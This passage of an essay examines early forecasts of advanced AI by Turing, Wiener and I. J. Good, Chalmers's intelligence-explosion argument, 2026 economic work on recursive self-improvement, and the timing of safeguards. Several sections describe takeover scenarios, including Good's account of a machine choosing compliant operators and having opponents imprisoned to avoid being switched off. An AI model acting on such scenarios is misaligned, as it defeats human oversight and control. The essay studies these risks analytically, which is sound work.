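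The *Science* article ends with a page headed "Time Scales", but it contains no forecast. Wiener had argued that people are too slow for their machines. He now added that science develops so slowly that fifty years are like a day in a person's life, so an individual scientist sees only a small part of what his work will lead to. Wiener therefore thought it naive to assume that people should always use new powers as soon as possible, and he asked scientists to use their full imagination to examine where those powers might lead. In the terms of the engineer's warning, this concerns lead time. He wanted people to look ahead before they used the machines, but he did not estimate how many years that would take.

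### Master chess in 10 to 25 years

In the 1960 article, Wiener gave a time frame for only one future machine, which would play chess. He explained that chess was harder to program than checkers because the opening, middle and end of the game each need a different strategy. Some friends working on these problems believed that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years. Wiener, who was not a chess expert, made no prediction of his own.

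Counting from 1960, the friends' forecast covers the years 1970 to 1985. Belle, a computer built at Bell Laboratories by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, reached master level near the end of that period. A photograph caption, the Computer History Museum's *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess Championship* (1982), dates Belle's first master's rating from the United States Chess Federation to 1982, while IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master* dates the title to 1983.

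One year may be for the rating and the other for the certificate. In a forum thread called *Question about Program called Belle*, a member of the team behind a rival program explains that a player needed a rating of at least 2200 over 24 or more games, and that Belle received its certificate at the 1983 world championship in New York. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dates that event to October and gives Belle's rating as 2250. But Mackenzie, who played against Belle on 21 February 1983, recalls that it was already the first computer with a master rating by then. So Belle more likely earned the rating in 1982, 22 years after Wiener's article. Either year falls within his forecast.

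Wiener reported almost the same forecast in *God and Golem, Inc.* in 1964, although he was less impressed with the machines by then. In 1960 he had said that they could "most certainly play a respectable amateur game", but now he called them "comparatively poor things" that seldom reached even the level of a competent amateur. His chess-playing friends still expected a master in ten to twenty-five years, which now meant 1974 to 1989, so Belle fits this forecast too. They also expected chess to stop interesting human players once machines reached the master class, if the game lasted that long, but people still play it in large numbers. As with the automatic factories, the forecast of when the machines would arrive was more accurate than the forecast of their effect on people.

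Belle also reached master level without the kind of learning that Wiener's warning begins with. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener discussed a machine that would look two moves ahead, and doubted that computers of the time were fast enough to search much further. He thought the most promising approach was for a machine to store every game it had played and learn from them. Belle relied mainly on search. According to IEEE Spectrum, it examined every possible move and reply, at first to a depth of four turns, counting each player's turn separately, and to a depth of eight by 1978.

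## How did I. J. Good come to expect an ultraintelligent machine before 2000?

Turing and Wiener gave or repeated dates for conversation, automatic factories and chess, while Good gave dates for a machine that would surpass people at everything. He published four forecasts between 1959 and 1970, with dates that moved from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and all four failed. He explained at length why he thought engineers could build such a machine, but very little of his reasoning concerned when they would do so.

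### Four forecasts in eleven years

Good made his first forecast in a lecture at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, the company had hired him as a consultant for a few weeks, partly to evaluate Rosenblatt's Perceptron. To work out how much money artificial brains deserved, he had to guess their chances of success. In the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. Counting from the lecture, that means about 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989.

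Good's estimate of 20 years applied only if someone built the brain within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not. This condition makes the forecast much weaker than it looks. Suppose "odds on" meant a 60 per cent chance, and the range was one standard deviation either way, so that a machine built within the hundred years had about an 84 per cent chance of arriving before the range's upper limit. The chance of having one by 1989 would then be 0.6 × 0.84, or about a half. Good gave neither percentage, but on any similar reading he allowed a substantial chance that no such machine would exist by then.

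In his 1962 chapter, Good gave a single year instead of a range. "For what it is worth", he wrote, he guessed that "all this" would happen in 1978. It isn't clear how much "all this" covered, because he had just described machines that would design better machines and take over the hardest problems of science, and also a single machine under the control of the United Nations. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as retrieving information, but he again thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling.

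Good published his essay on the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, but he had finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. In its conclusions he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people need to make. The phrase means only a probability above 50 per cent, and it applies to both claims together.

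The last date comes from *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), which sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of them then still to come. Its estimate for the ultraintelligent machine is "c. 1994 ± 10", as quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

| Year | What Good forecast | His wording | Dates implied | Years remaining |
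|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if within 100 years | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | "my guess" | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984 to 2004 | 24 (14 to 34) |

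The first row concerns a slightly different machine from the last two. But Good argued in the lecture that a mechanical brain probably wouldn't be really useful until it was close to a critical size, after which very good machines would soon be plentiful. If he was right, the useful brain and the intelligence explosion would arrive at nearly the same time.

Good's best guess for the date moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970. The change had started by May 1964. In the 1965 essay he expected that people working closely with computers would do impressive things "by say 1980", and that this would encourage large grants for further development. A machine that still needed those grants could hardly be finished in 1978. He seems to have kept moving the date later. In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Arthur C. Clarke credited Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research,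 with showing in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains. The IEEE Computer Society reports that Good later wished Clarke had written "1990s".

His dates were early, though other people had similar ones. Muehlhauser quotes a 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, which says a US Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would match adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. Good's 1970 estimate of 24 years was sooner than most of these researchers expected, even though he was forecasting a machine far better than an adult human.

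### What the machine would cost and what it was worth

In 1962 Good gave a range for the cost but not for the date. He estimated 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. In the 1959 lecture he had suggested $100 million for a machine good enough to design a better one.

Good based his central guess of $500 million in 1962 on the human cerebral cortex, which he said had some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). This works out at five cents a neuron. He added that he might have overestimated, because future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons. In the 1965 essay, he thought that copying a brain outright might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. That is 200 times his central guess of 1962.

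Good then estimated the machine's value. An economist named Carter had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at at least £100,000 million, and Good called this amount one keynes. He thought a million keynes might not be extravagant for a machine that gave humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, and even that would be hard to raise before the machine existed. On these figures, the investment would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

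The calculation strongly favors trying to build the machine only if its value is positive, and Good wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. If the machine is as likely to do a million keynes of harm as a million keynes of benefit, the expected gain is zero and the calculation gives no reason to build it. Good didn't estimate the chances of the two outcomes.

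### Why he thought engineers could build it

In the 1959 lecture Good said that engineers could either analyse an intelligent activity such as chess and write a program for it, or imitate the physiology of the brain. He thought an efficient machine would eventually combine the two approaches. An ordinary computer would handle the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, and partly random networks would handle the rest. He compared this division to the one between the conscious and the unconscious mind. The networks were attractive because engineers might be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. A large enough random network would contain every circuit the machine could ever need, and training would strengthen the useful ones.

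Good was not especially impressed by the Perceptron itself. Rosenblatt had said at a recent symposium that his newer mathematical work replaced his older work but was also wrong, and Good could find no proper report of the experiments. He credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name and stimulating interest, and thought it was reasonable to try to prove theorems about such networks.

The main argument against success was the size of the brain. Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons and added that a chimpanzee has almost as many. He weighed this against the speed and reliability of electronics, the limited success of existing programs, and the wastefulness of evolution, which works blindly, whereas engineers can select intelligently. He acknowledged that evolution had also had a very long time and a wide area to work in.

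In 1962 Good argued from the history of evolution that the hard part would be building a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, he pointed out, and the baby's ancestors were human for only the last million. If "billions" means three billion, that is one part in three thousand. He therefore thought the steps from the lizard to a baby and a baby Newton would be mostly a matter of money. People could then educate the young Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design its successor.

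Good assumed, without giving a reason, that evolution's slow steps were the difficult ones. His remark about chimpanzees also counts against this assumption. If a chimpanzee has almost as many neurons as a person, then something besides the number of neurons must explain the difference between them, and engineers would have to find out what it is.

Good recorded some objections in his notes to the chapter. Robert Fairthorne had told him that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks were too small. Good also wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise and "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as the difficulty of carrying a bigger head.

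The last step, from ordinary human ability to something far beyond it, looked easy to Good. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

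### The subassembly theory

Most of the 1965 essay is about how the brain stores and recalls meanings, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network that worked in a similar way. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. An assembly is a large number of neurons, spread through the cortex, that are active together for up to about half a second and largely quieten other neurons during that time. It corresponds to a single element of thought, such as a word or a familiar phrase.

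Good added subassemblies, which are smaller and more tightly connected groups within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These subassemblies, along with what the person is seeing and hearing, help determine which assembly becomes active next, so they act as a short-term memory.

Good illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. They can't work out the next digit from the last one alone, since a 5 is sometimes followed by a 9 and sometimes by a 3. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part they have memorised, any six consecutive digits determine the next one. For example, 415926 is followed only by 5. Subassemblies left over from the previous six digits could carry this information if they die away at different rates, which would preserve the order of the digits.

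Good also estimated how much of the cortex a single word might use, with a formula from a filing system based on punched cards. Each index term in this system has its own set of positions on the card, chosen at random, and a document's card has holes for all of its terms. The system can distinguish the most documents when about half of the positions have holes. If each term uses a fraction f of the positions, and each card carries m terms, then

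(1 − f)ᵐ = ½

Good took m to be 20 because the game Twenty Questions is reasonably fair. This makes f, the fraction of the cortex's neurons that a word would occupy, about 0.034, or some 170 million neurons. He said the result was not much better than a guess.

If recall involves that many neurons at once, a computer that deals with a few items at a time is badly suited to it. Good concluded that the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working simultaneously. By his figures, five billion neurons with about two thousand connections each make ten trillion connections, so even a machine a million times as fast as the brain would have to handle ten million of them at a time. Wiring such a machine would be difficult, so he suggested giving its elements tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two artificial neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly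 the same frequency, and training would strengthen the connection by improving the tuning.

He did not claim that all this was necessary. Neurons are unreliable, and a machine made of reliable parts might need less parallel working. He also thought engineers could make up for a less ingenious design with more money and complexity. A well-designed machine with a billion components might learn to be ultraintelligent, and so might a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many.

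### Which steps pointed to a year

Nearly all of these steps concern only whether the machine could be built. The lizard argument and the doubling of cost describe how hard one stage is compared with another. The neuron count gives a size, and the subassembly theory gives a rough design. Someone could accept all of these and still expect the machine as early as 1980 or as late as 2280.

Good did put dates on component speed. In 1959 he thought electronic units might be a million times as fast as neurons in ten years. In a 1962 speculation quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, he supposed that by 1978 a machine of a million very fast units might well be large enough to model the cerebral cortex. He also chose 1978 for the arrival of the intelligent machine in his 1962 chapter, so he may have been dating the hardware and assuming that the rest would be ready by then.

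Good had no estimate of how long it would take to find the right design, and he knew that this was the uncertain part. He wrote in 1965 that he was offering no blueprint, and that many people would have to talk big and others build small before anyone could start to design the machine. In 1959 he forecast 20 years, and in 1965 the end of the century. Both forecasts were well-informed judgments about how fast research would go, and didn't follow from anything he calculated.

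### How far each text is a warning

Of these texts, the 1959 lecture contains Good's earliest and strongest warning. He said that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how.

Good expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, partly because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His recommendation did not depend on the year he guessed.

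The 1962 chapter is much more cheerful. Good foresaw overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots. But he expected suitably motivated machines to suggest remedies. The main danger he named was conflict between several machines, so he wanted just one, under the United Nations. Even rival American and Russian machines did not worry him much. He wrote that they would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which might lead to world government.

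Good opened the 1965 essay with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", which implies that delay is dangerous. He did not explain the claim there, though he later suggested that the machines might solve problems made by "microbes and men". A reader who took the opening sentence as the essay's message would want to build the machine as quickly as possible.

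Good's caution comes two pages later, where he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This seems circular, because people need a docile machine before they can get its advice on control. They could still use the advice to keep a friendly machine friendly, or to control its successors, but they would have to make the first machine docile without its help. Good's 1959 advice about giving machines the right aim addressed that problem more directly.

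Near the start of the essay, Good made the machine's benefits depend on its docility, but he attached no year to this proviso. He forecast the machine by 2000 in the conclusions, some forty-five pages later, where he repeated that it would be the last invention people need make but left out the proviso. He did not say anywhere in the essay that people would lose control by 2000.

By 1970 Good was suggesting that people start an association to deal with the danger. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012), quotes his reasons at length. Good thought that even a small chance of having the machine soon would justify considering it, because the repercussions, "good or bad", would be so enormous. He hoped that the implications and safeguards would have been thoroughly discussed by 1980, fourteen years before his central estimate for the machine but only four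 before the earliest date in his range.

Good also discussed the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power, which Turing had mentioned in 1951 as a way of keeping machines subservient. Wiener had objected that operators might not know in time that they needed to. Good objected that the machine could choose its operators. It could recommend well-paid older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' motivation, if possible, as they should with politicians.

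This is the most definite account of losing control in any of Good's four texts, yet he was oddly calm about the worst outcome. He wrote that if machines replaced people and were not conscious, they would form a "zombie" society of no value to anyone. He thought even this would be preferable to many human societies, whose value had been less than zero because most people in them had lived in misery.

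Good did not settle on one view of how to make the machines safe. In a 1982 passage that lukeprog quotes, he asked whether people had to solve the old problems of philosophy before designing an ethical machine. He could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. This approach relies on the machine in the same way as his 1965 proviso.

### The end of the century and Good's change of mind

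Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000, or by 2004, when the last of Good's ranges ended. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) still wrote that people "may" create human-level AI, a much lower standard, this century.

Good had become more worried in the meantime. Soon after Good died in 2009, the documentary film-maker James Barrat visited Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had lived since 1967. Good's assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She gave him a short autobiography that Good had written in the third person in 1998, when he received a Computer Pioneer Award. Barrat quotes a passage from it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. In the passage, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 essay, explained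 that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and added of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

The story is plausible, but it depends on one document that few people have seen. Barrat says that nobody read the autobiography aloud at the ceremony and that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. The award profile on the IEEE Computer Society's website confirms the prize and the year and lists Good's posts and honours in detail, but it doesn't mention extinction. Barrat makes small mistakes elsewhere, such as putting Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley instead of Hut 8, and dating the evaluation of the Perceptron to 1960, more than a year after Good had lectured on it. These mistakes are no reason to doubt a passage that he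 quotes word for word from a paper he had in his hands.

In March 2005 Virginia Tech, Good's university, reprinted the 1965 text in a three-page technical report. Good's opening still has the word "survival", which might seem to contradict him, but a reprint is little evidence of what he believed forty years later.

If the passage is genuine, Good changed his mind because his view of rivalry between nations had changed, not because a forecast date had passed. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to join together peacefully, but by 1998 he thought that competition would stop people from holding any of the machines back. In 1998 the date forecast in the essay was still two years away, and the outer limit of the 1970 forecast was six years away. The lines that Barrat quotes give no year for the takeover.

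## Do the arguments for danger need a date?

Turing, Wiener and Good did not need an arrival date to argue that machines could be dangerous. Their conclusions follow just as well without the years. Each argument has a weak premise, but none of these premises is a date. People do need some idea of the date to conclude that they should start preparing now.

### Turing's argument

Turing's two talks of 1951 together give this argument:

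1. People can build machines that closely simulate the behaviour of the human mind.
2. Such machines would come to outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.
3. Machines that outstripped human powers would take control.
4. Therefore people can build machines that would eventually take control.

Turing gave the end of the century as his date for the imitation game and the next millennium as his time frame for the danger, but his argument for the danger depends on neither. It also doesn't need his remark that the machines would "not take long" to outstrip people, because a slow overtaking leads to the same conclusion at a later date. The speed does affect how much warning people would get. Muehlhauser's timeline makes it sound essential to the argument as well, because it lists the passage as a potentially rapid transition from machine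 intelligence to machine takeover.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Turing gave almost no argument for it beyond the reference to Butler's *Erewhon*. The first two premises could both be true and people could still be in charge. A machine could think better than any person but have no means of running anything, or no inclination to. People might also manage to keep it subservient by cutting the power, as Turing imagined in the May broadcast.

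### Wiener's argument

Wiener's article of 1960 was about machines that people were already building:

1. A learning machine can act faster than its operators can understand what it is doing.
2. Operators who do not understand the machine in time cannot stop it before its actions are irrevocable.
3. The purpose that people give a machine may leave out something they care about.
4. A machine that pursues an incomplete purpose can destroy what its owners left out.
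5. Therefore a learning machine can do disastrous harm before anyone knows to stop it.

This argument depends on time, but only on lengths of time. Wiener thought the trouble came from two controllers working together at very different speeds, and he added that it would arise whichever of them was the faster. His point can be put as an inequality. People lose control when

time to notice + time to understand + time to act > time until the harm is irrevocable

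Wiener illustrated the point with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes back. If the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, Wiener wrote, he might have drowned before he found it. The danger comes from the water rising faster than the boy can find the charm, so the argument applies equally in 1960 or 2060.

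The fourth premise is the weakest. Wiener wrote that people should expect "disastrous results" wherever two agencies foreign to each other try to achieve a common purpose, but in the next sentence he called the results of communicating that purpose incompletely "unsatisfactory", which is a much weaker claim. Almost every instruction leaves something out, and the usual result is a nuisance. It leads to disaster only if somebody has also put the machine in charge of something important, such as missiles, with no chance to inspect its work. Wiener had reasons to fear that governments would do this, but he could not show that they would.

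### Good's argument

Good's essay of 1965 contains the most explicit argument of the three:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
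5. People could control machines so far ahead of them only if the first one were docile enough to tell them how.
6. Therefore, if people build an ultraintelligent machine that is not docile, they will lose control.

Deleting Good's forecast of a machine by 2000 changes none of the six lines. Premise 4 is the weakest, though Good was confident of it, because premise 3 is only that one machine could design a better one, and an explosion needs a long series of improvements that do not dwindle.

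### From a better designer to an explosion

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) filled in the steps that Good skipped. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than any of them. Because it is also better at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than the best that people could design. People designed the first machine, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. By similar reasoning, its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.

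This shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. The missing assumption, which Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and thought opponents would probably do best to attack it.

In Chalmers's example of the diminishing-returns objection, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines go on improving for ever, but their total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. If every generation improved by 10 per cent instead, the machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original after 49 generations. Good's premises do not determine which of these series to expect.

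Chalmers also mentioned that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. He replied that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave some reasons to expect large returns. They wrote it for the Singularity Institute, which by then aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They agreed that researchers make the easiest improvements first, and that this works against the machines' growing ability. But they thought that software was holding AI back, so by the time someone wrote the right program there might be a glut of hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also argued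 that humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and "possibly" the dumbest, so there is no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit. These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but they give little indication of how quickly improvements would become harder to find.

Good (1962) had raised a different obstacle, that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. This addresses the machine's motive but not the possibility that each enlargement would help less than the last.

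Diminishing returns cast more doubt on Good's word "unquestionably" than on his conclusion about control. His ultraintelligent machine by definition far surpasses everyone, even if it never designs anything. The objection matters more if the first machine is only slightly cleverer than its makers, as Chalmers assumed at the start of his argument. If improvement then stops at 21 per cent, people may still be able to manage the result.

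### AI research in 2026

By 2026 economists had some evidence about whether using AI in AI research makes progress self-reinforcing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something else it needs. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which is more than Good claimed.

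They work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Suppose that someone improves AI algorithms by 1 per cent. The better algorithms make AI more capable, the more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the extra research improves the algorithms again. Progress accelerates by itself if this last improvement is more than 1 per cent, and it fizzles out if the improvement is less. In symbols, the condition is

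r × e × c > 1

where r is the response of algorithms to research effort, e the response of research effort to AI capability, and c the response of capability to better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They put c at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests of AI models. The condition then requires e to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

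The best figure they could find for comparison was about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9 per cent, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

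The comparison suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but small changes to the inputs can reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms as a whole have been improving tenfold a year. That figure alone would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. Another estimate they cite, 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, would raise the threshold to 18 per cent. The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, which can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added 19 per cent.

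Cunningham and colleagues, however, think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very probably too high. They add that AI raises research output by less than it speeds up human tasks, because research also needs things like computing power for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a second way to estimate e. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by a number that measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI models before e reached 0.15. The team has no data on the actual share but thinks it is probably still low.

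OpenAI's use of AI for coding seems to be rising fast. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. These figures show that OpenAI's researchers found the agents worth using, but not that algorithms were improving any faster as a result.

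Two of the nine economists described the calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of the most advanced AI. They wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming and that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

One experiment gives some support to the diminishing-returns objection. According to The Decoder, METR had six AI models work on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further one per cent took them about 16 hours of work. The AI models started from an advanced record set in March 2026, could spend up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares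 an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but gets only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, research will speed up for a while each time AI becomes able to find a new set of improvements, and then progress will depend on people again.

A burst can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take equal time, and AI can speed up just one of them. Even if AI makes that one instantaneous, training will be only twice as fast.

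Researchers at Anthropic are more confident than the economists that AI will soon do AI research by itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. They also report an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the models of 2025. But a machine that builds its successor unaided would satisfy only Good's third premise, because the successor might be a little better and the next one hardly better at all.

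The danger may arrive at that earlier point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might make people more likely to lose control, and that securing and monitoring the systems would then matter much more. This warning is close to Good's fifth premise and does not require the successors to improve at an accelerating rate.

### What Chalmers meant by "before long"

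Chalmers did more than delete Good's date. He rebuilt the argument so that it didn't need one. He used AI+ to mean a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. In his shortest version, which includes no dates or timescales, he argues that there will be AI+, that if there is AI+ there will be AI++, and that there will therefore be AI++.

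In his fuller version, Chalmers put time back in brackets. He wrote that human-level AI will come "before long", AI+ "soon after" that and AI++ "soon after" that, unless a "defeater" such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it. He stipulated that "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, but said the precise values were not too important. Good had predicted his machine by 2000, and Chalmers thought replacing decades with centuries made the prediction conservative instead of radical.

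Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He kept both estimates out of his premises, so the argument does not depend on either being right. He also left the speed of the transition out of his proof that AI+ leads to AI++. He argued separately that AI++ would come "soon after" AI+, supposing that such machines would run on much faster hardware than the brain. Someone who rejects that supposition can still accept that AI++ will come eventually.

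The loose phrases make the argument less likely to be wrong, but also less useful to anyone who has to prepare. In *When Is “Soon”?*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasted Chalmers's "within centuries" with a scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. Both a weekend and thirty years can count as "soon after" in Chalmers's sense. Governments could pass laws, test them and correct their mistakes over thirty years, but over a weekend they would have to rely on the safeguards they already had.

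### Twenty years of lead time

Suppose safeguards take 20 years to develop and are useful only if finished before the machine exists. Then whether to begin at once depends on when the machine is likely to arrive. Good's "c. 1994 ± 10" and Turing's "next millennium" give very different answers, but neither man said how likely the machine was to arrive in each year, so using either phrase to decide requires an assumption about those probabilities.

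Safeguards begun in 1970 would be ready in 1990. If the arrival date of Good's machine follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 1994 and a standard deviation of 10 years, then 1990 is 0.4 standard deviations before the mean, and the chance that the machine arrives before the safeguards are ready is about 35 per cent. If Turing's danger is certain to arrive within the thousand years after 1951, and is equally likely to arrive in any of them, the chance that it arrives in the first 20 years is 20/1,000, or 2 per cent.

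These percentages are the chance that even an immediate start is too late. They don't measure the benefit of starting at once, which depends on how an immediate start compares with waiting.

| When work on safeguards begins | Chance that the machine comes first, on the assumption about Good | Chance that the machine comes first, on the assumption about Turing |
|---|---|---|
| At once (1970 for Good, 1951 for Turing) | 34.5% | 2% |
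| After 10 years | 72.6% | 3% |
| After 20 years | 94.5% | 4% |

Starting at once instead of ten years later lowers the chance of being unprepared by 38 percentage points on the assumption about Good, and by one point on the assumption about Turing. If the safeguards would certainly work and the loss without them would be the same in both cases, the head start reduces the expected loss by 38 times as much under Good's forecast as under Turing's, even though the danger claim is the same.

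If the loss is the end of humanity, a small research programme that removes only 1 per cent of the risk may still be worth its cost. Good made much the same argument in 1970, and Chalmers wrote that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was reason enough to consider what people could do about it. A distant date therefore weakens the case for starting now but does not defeat it.

The 38 points depend heavily on the assumptions. The normal distribution makes the machine almost certain to arrive by 2020. If there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody ever builds it, every figure in the column for Good halves, and the benefit of the head start falls to 19 points. A shorter lead time also reduces the benefit. If safeguards take only five years, the chance that the machine comes first is about 3 per cent with an immediate start and 18 per cent with a ten-year delay, a difference of 15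 or 16 points. Under the assumption about Turing, the same delay raises that chance by one point whatever the lead time is.

The calculation also assumes that the work takes 20 years whenever it begins, but Yudkowsky and colleagues expected it to become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. If the work would take 20 years starting in 1970 but only 10 starting in 1980, it would finish in 1990 either way. They concluded that people should begin with work whose benefits compound over time, such as theories of machines that can modify themselves without changing their goals, better methods of forecasting, and ways for countries to avoid an arms race. Such work is worth starting early even when the date is very uncertain, because later researchers can build on it.

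### Whether an undated danger can compete

Someone could accept all of this and still object that a danger without a date will never get attention or money. A government that plans five years ahead cannot do much with "at some stage". Economists often make the problem worse by discounting, which means giving future losses less weight than present ones. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss 24 years away counts for about half its size, and a loss 500 years away counts for less than a two-millionth. A government can refuse to discount human lives, but it still has to choose between this danger and others, some of which have deadlines.

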